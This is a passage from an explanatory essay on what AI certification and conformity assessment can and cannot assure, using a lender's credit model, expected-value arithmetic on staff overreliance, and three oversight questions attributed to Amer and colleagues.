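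These schemes provide less assurance about ethics than their names may suggest. Aviation certification concerns safety, an ethical matter on which nearly everyone agrees. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, but it sets no maximum gap in approval rates and does not specify whether to use demographic parity or equalised odds. A provider could keep excellent records, manage risks thoroughly and monitor its model carefully, and still sell a model whose decisions many people would call unjust. Its conformity assessment would be good evidence that the provider had looked for problems and that somebody is responsible for fixing them.

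### Whether certificates give false comfort

A true certificate can still do harm if people rely on it for more than it covers. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a shift that causes 20 wrongful refusals a month, and attentive staff notice it after two months. The expected number of wrongful refusals is $0.1 \times 20 \times 2 = 4$ a year. Now suppose certification improves the model and halves the chance of such a shift, but staff now trust the model, so they take six months to notice. The expected number rises to $0.05 \times 20 \times 6 = 6$ a year.

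The available evidence on whether people relax this much is indirect. Amer and colleagues, whose theorem concerns guards on language models, cite a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. The survey found a correlation in self-reports and did not study certificates. Amer and colleagues also mention experiments in which a different interface made people rely less on a system's advice, which suggests that overreliance depends partly on presentation. The new interface did not help all participants equally, and it made the system less pleasant to use.

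Defenders of certificates can reply that lenders will use models anyway, and that people decide better when they know the limits. A regulator who reads only "at most 0.7% violations" can accept or reject the model. If she also knows that the figure assumes an untested detection rate of 90%, and would be 1.5% at a rate of 50%, she can require an officer to handle every application with foreign documents, or ask for a review of 5,000 new files after three months.

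This reply is convincing for regulators and lenders, who have the time to read the conditions and the power to act on them, but less so for an applicant who sees a badge on a website. An expiry date and a telephone number may be more useful to her than a confidence level.

Amer and colleagues take a middle position. They consider it an ethical failure to promise more than the evidence supports, and a moral failure to use either the promise or its impossibility as an excuse to avoid responsibility. They want policymakers to ask three questions of anyone who proposes a system or a restriction.

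- **What, precisely, is being assured?** The answer should separate what somebody has proved, what somebody has measured and what people merely expect. The lender's 0.7% mixes a measured rate for past applicants with expectations about future ones, so it should publish the parts as well as the total.
- **What might the restriction cost?** A fallback that approves everyone never refuses a person because of a clerical error, so it is perfectly sound for that rule. It would also give some people debts they cannot pay. A fallback that refuses everyone prevents bad loans but turns away people who would have repaid, and a count of bad loans would not include them.
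- **Who can question and repair the system?** Amer and colleagues do not accept a human approval step alone as responsible oversight. The people in charge need information, time and authority. An officer with ten minutes for each file and no power to suspend the model lacks at least two of these.

The second question is easy to neglect because wrongly refused applicants often disappear from the lender's records. To answer it, the lender has to find out what happened to some of the people it turned away or kept waiting.
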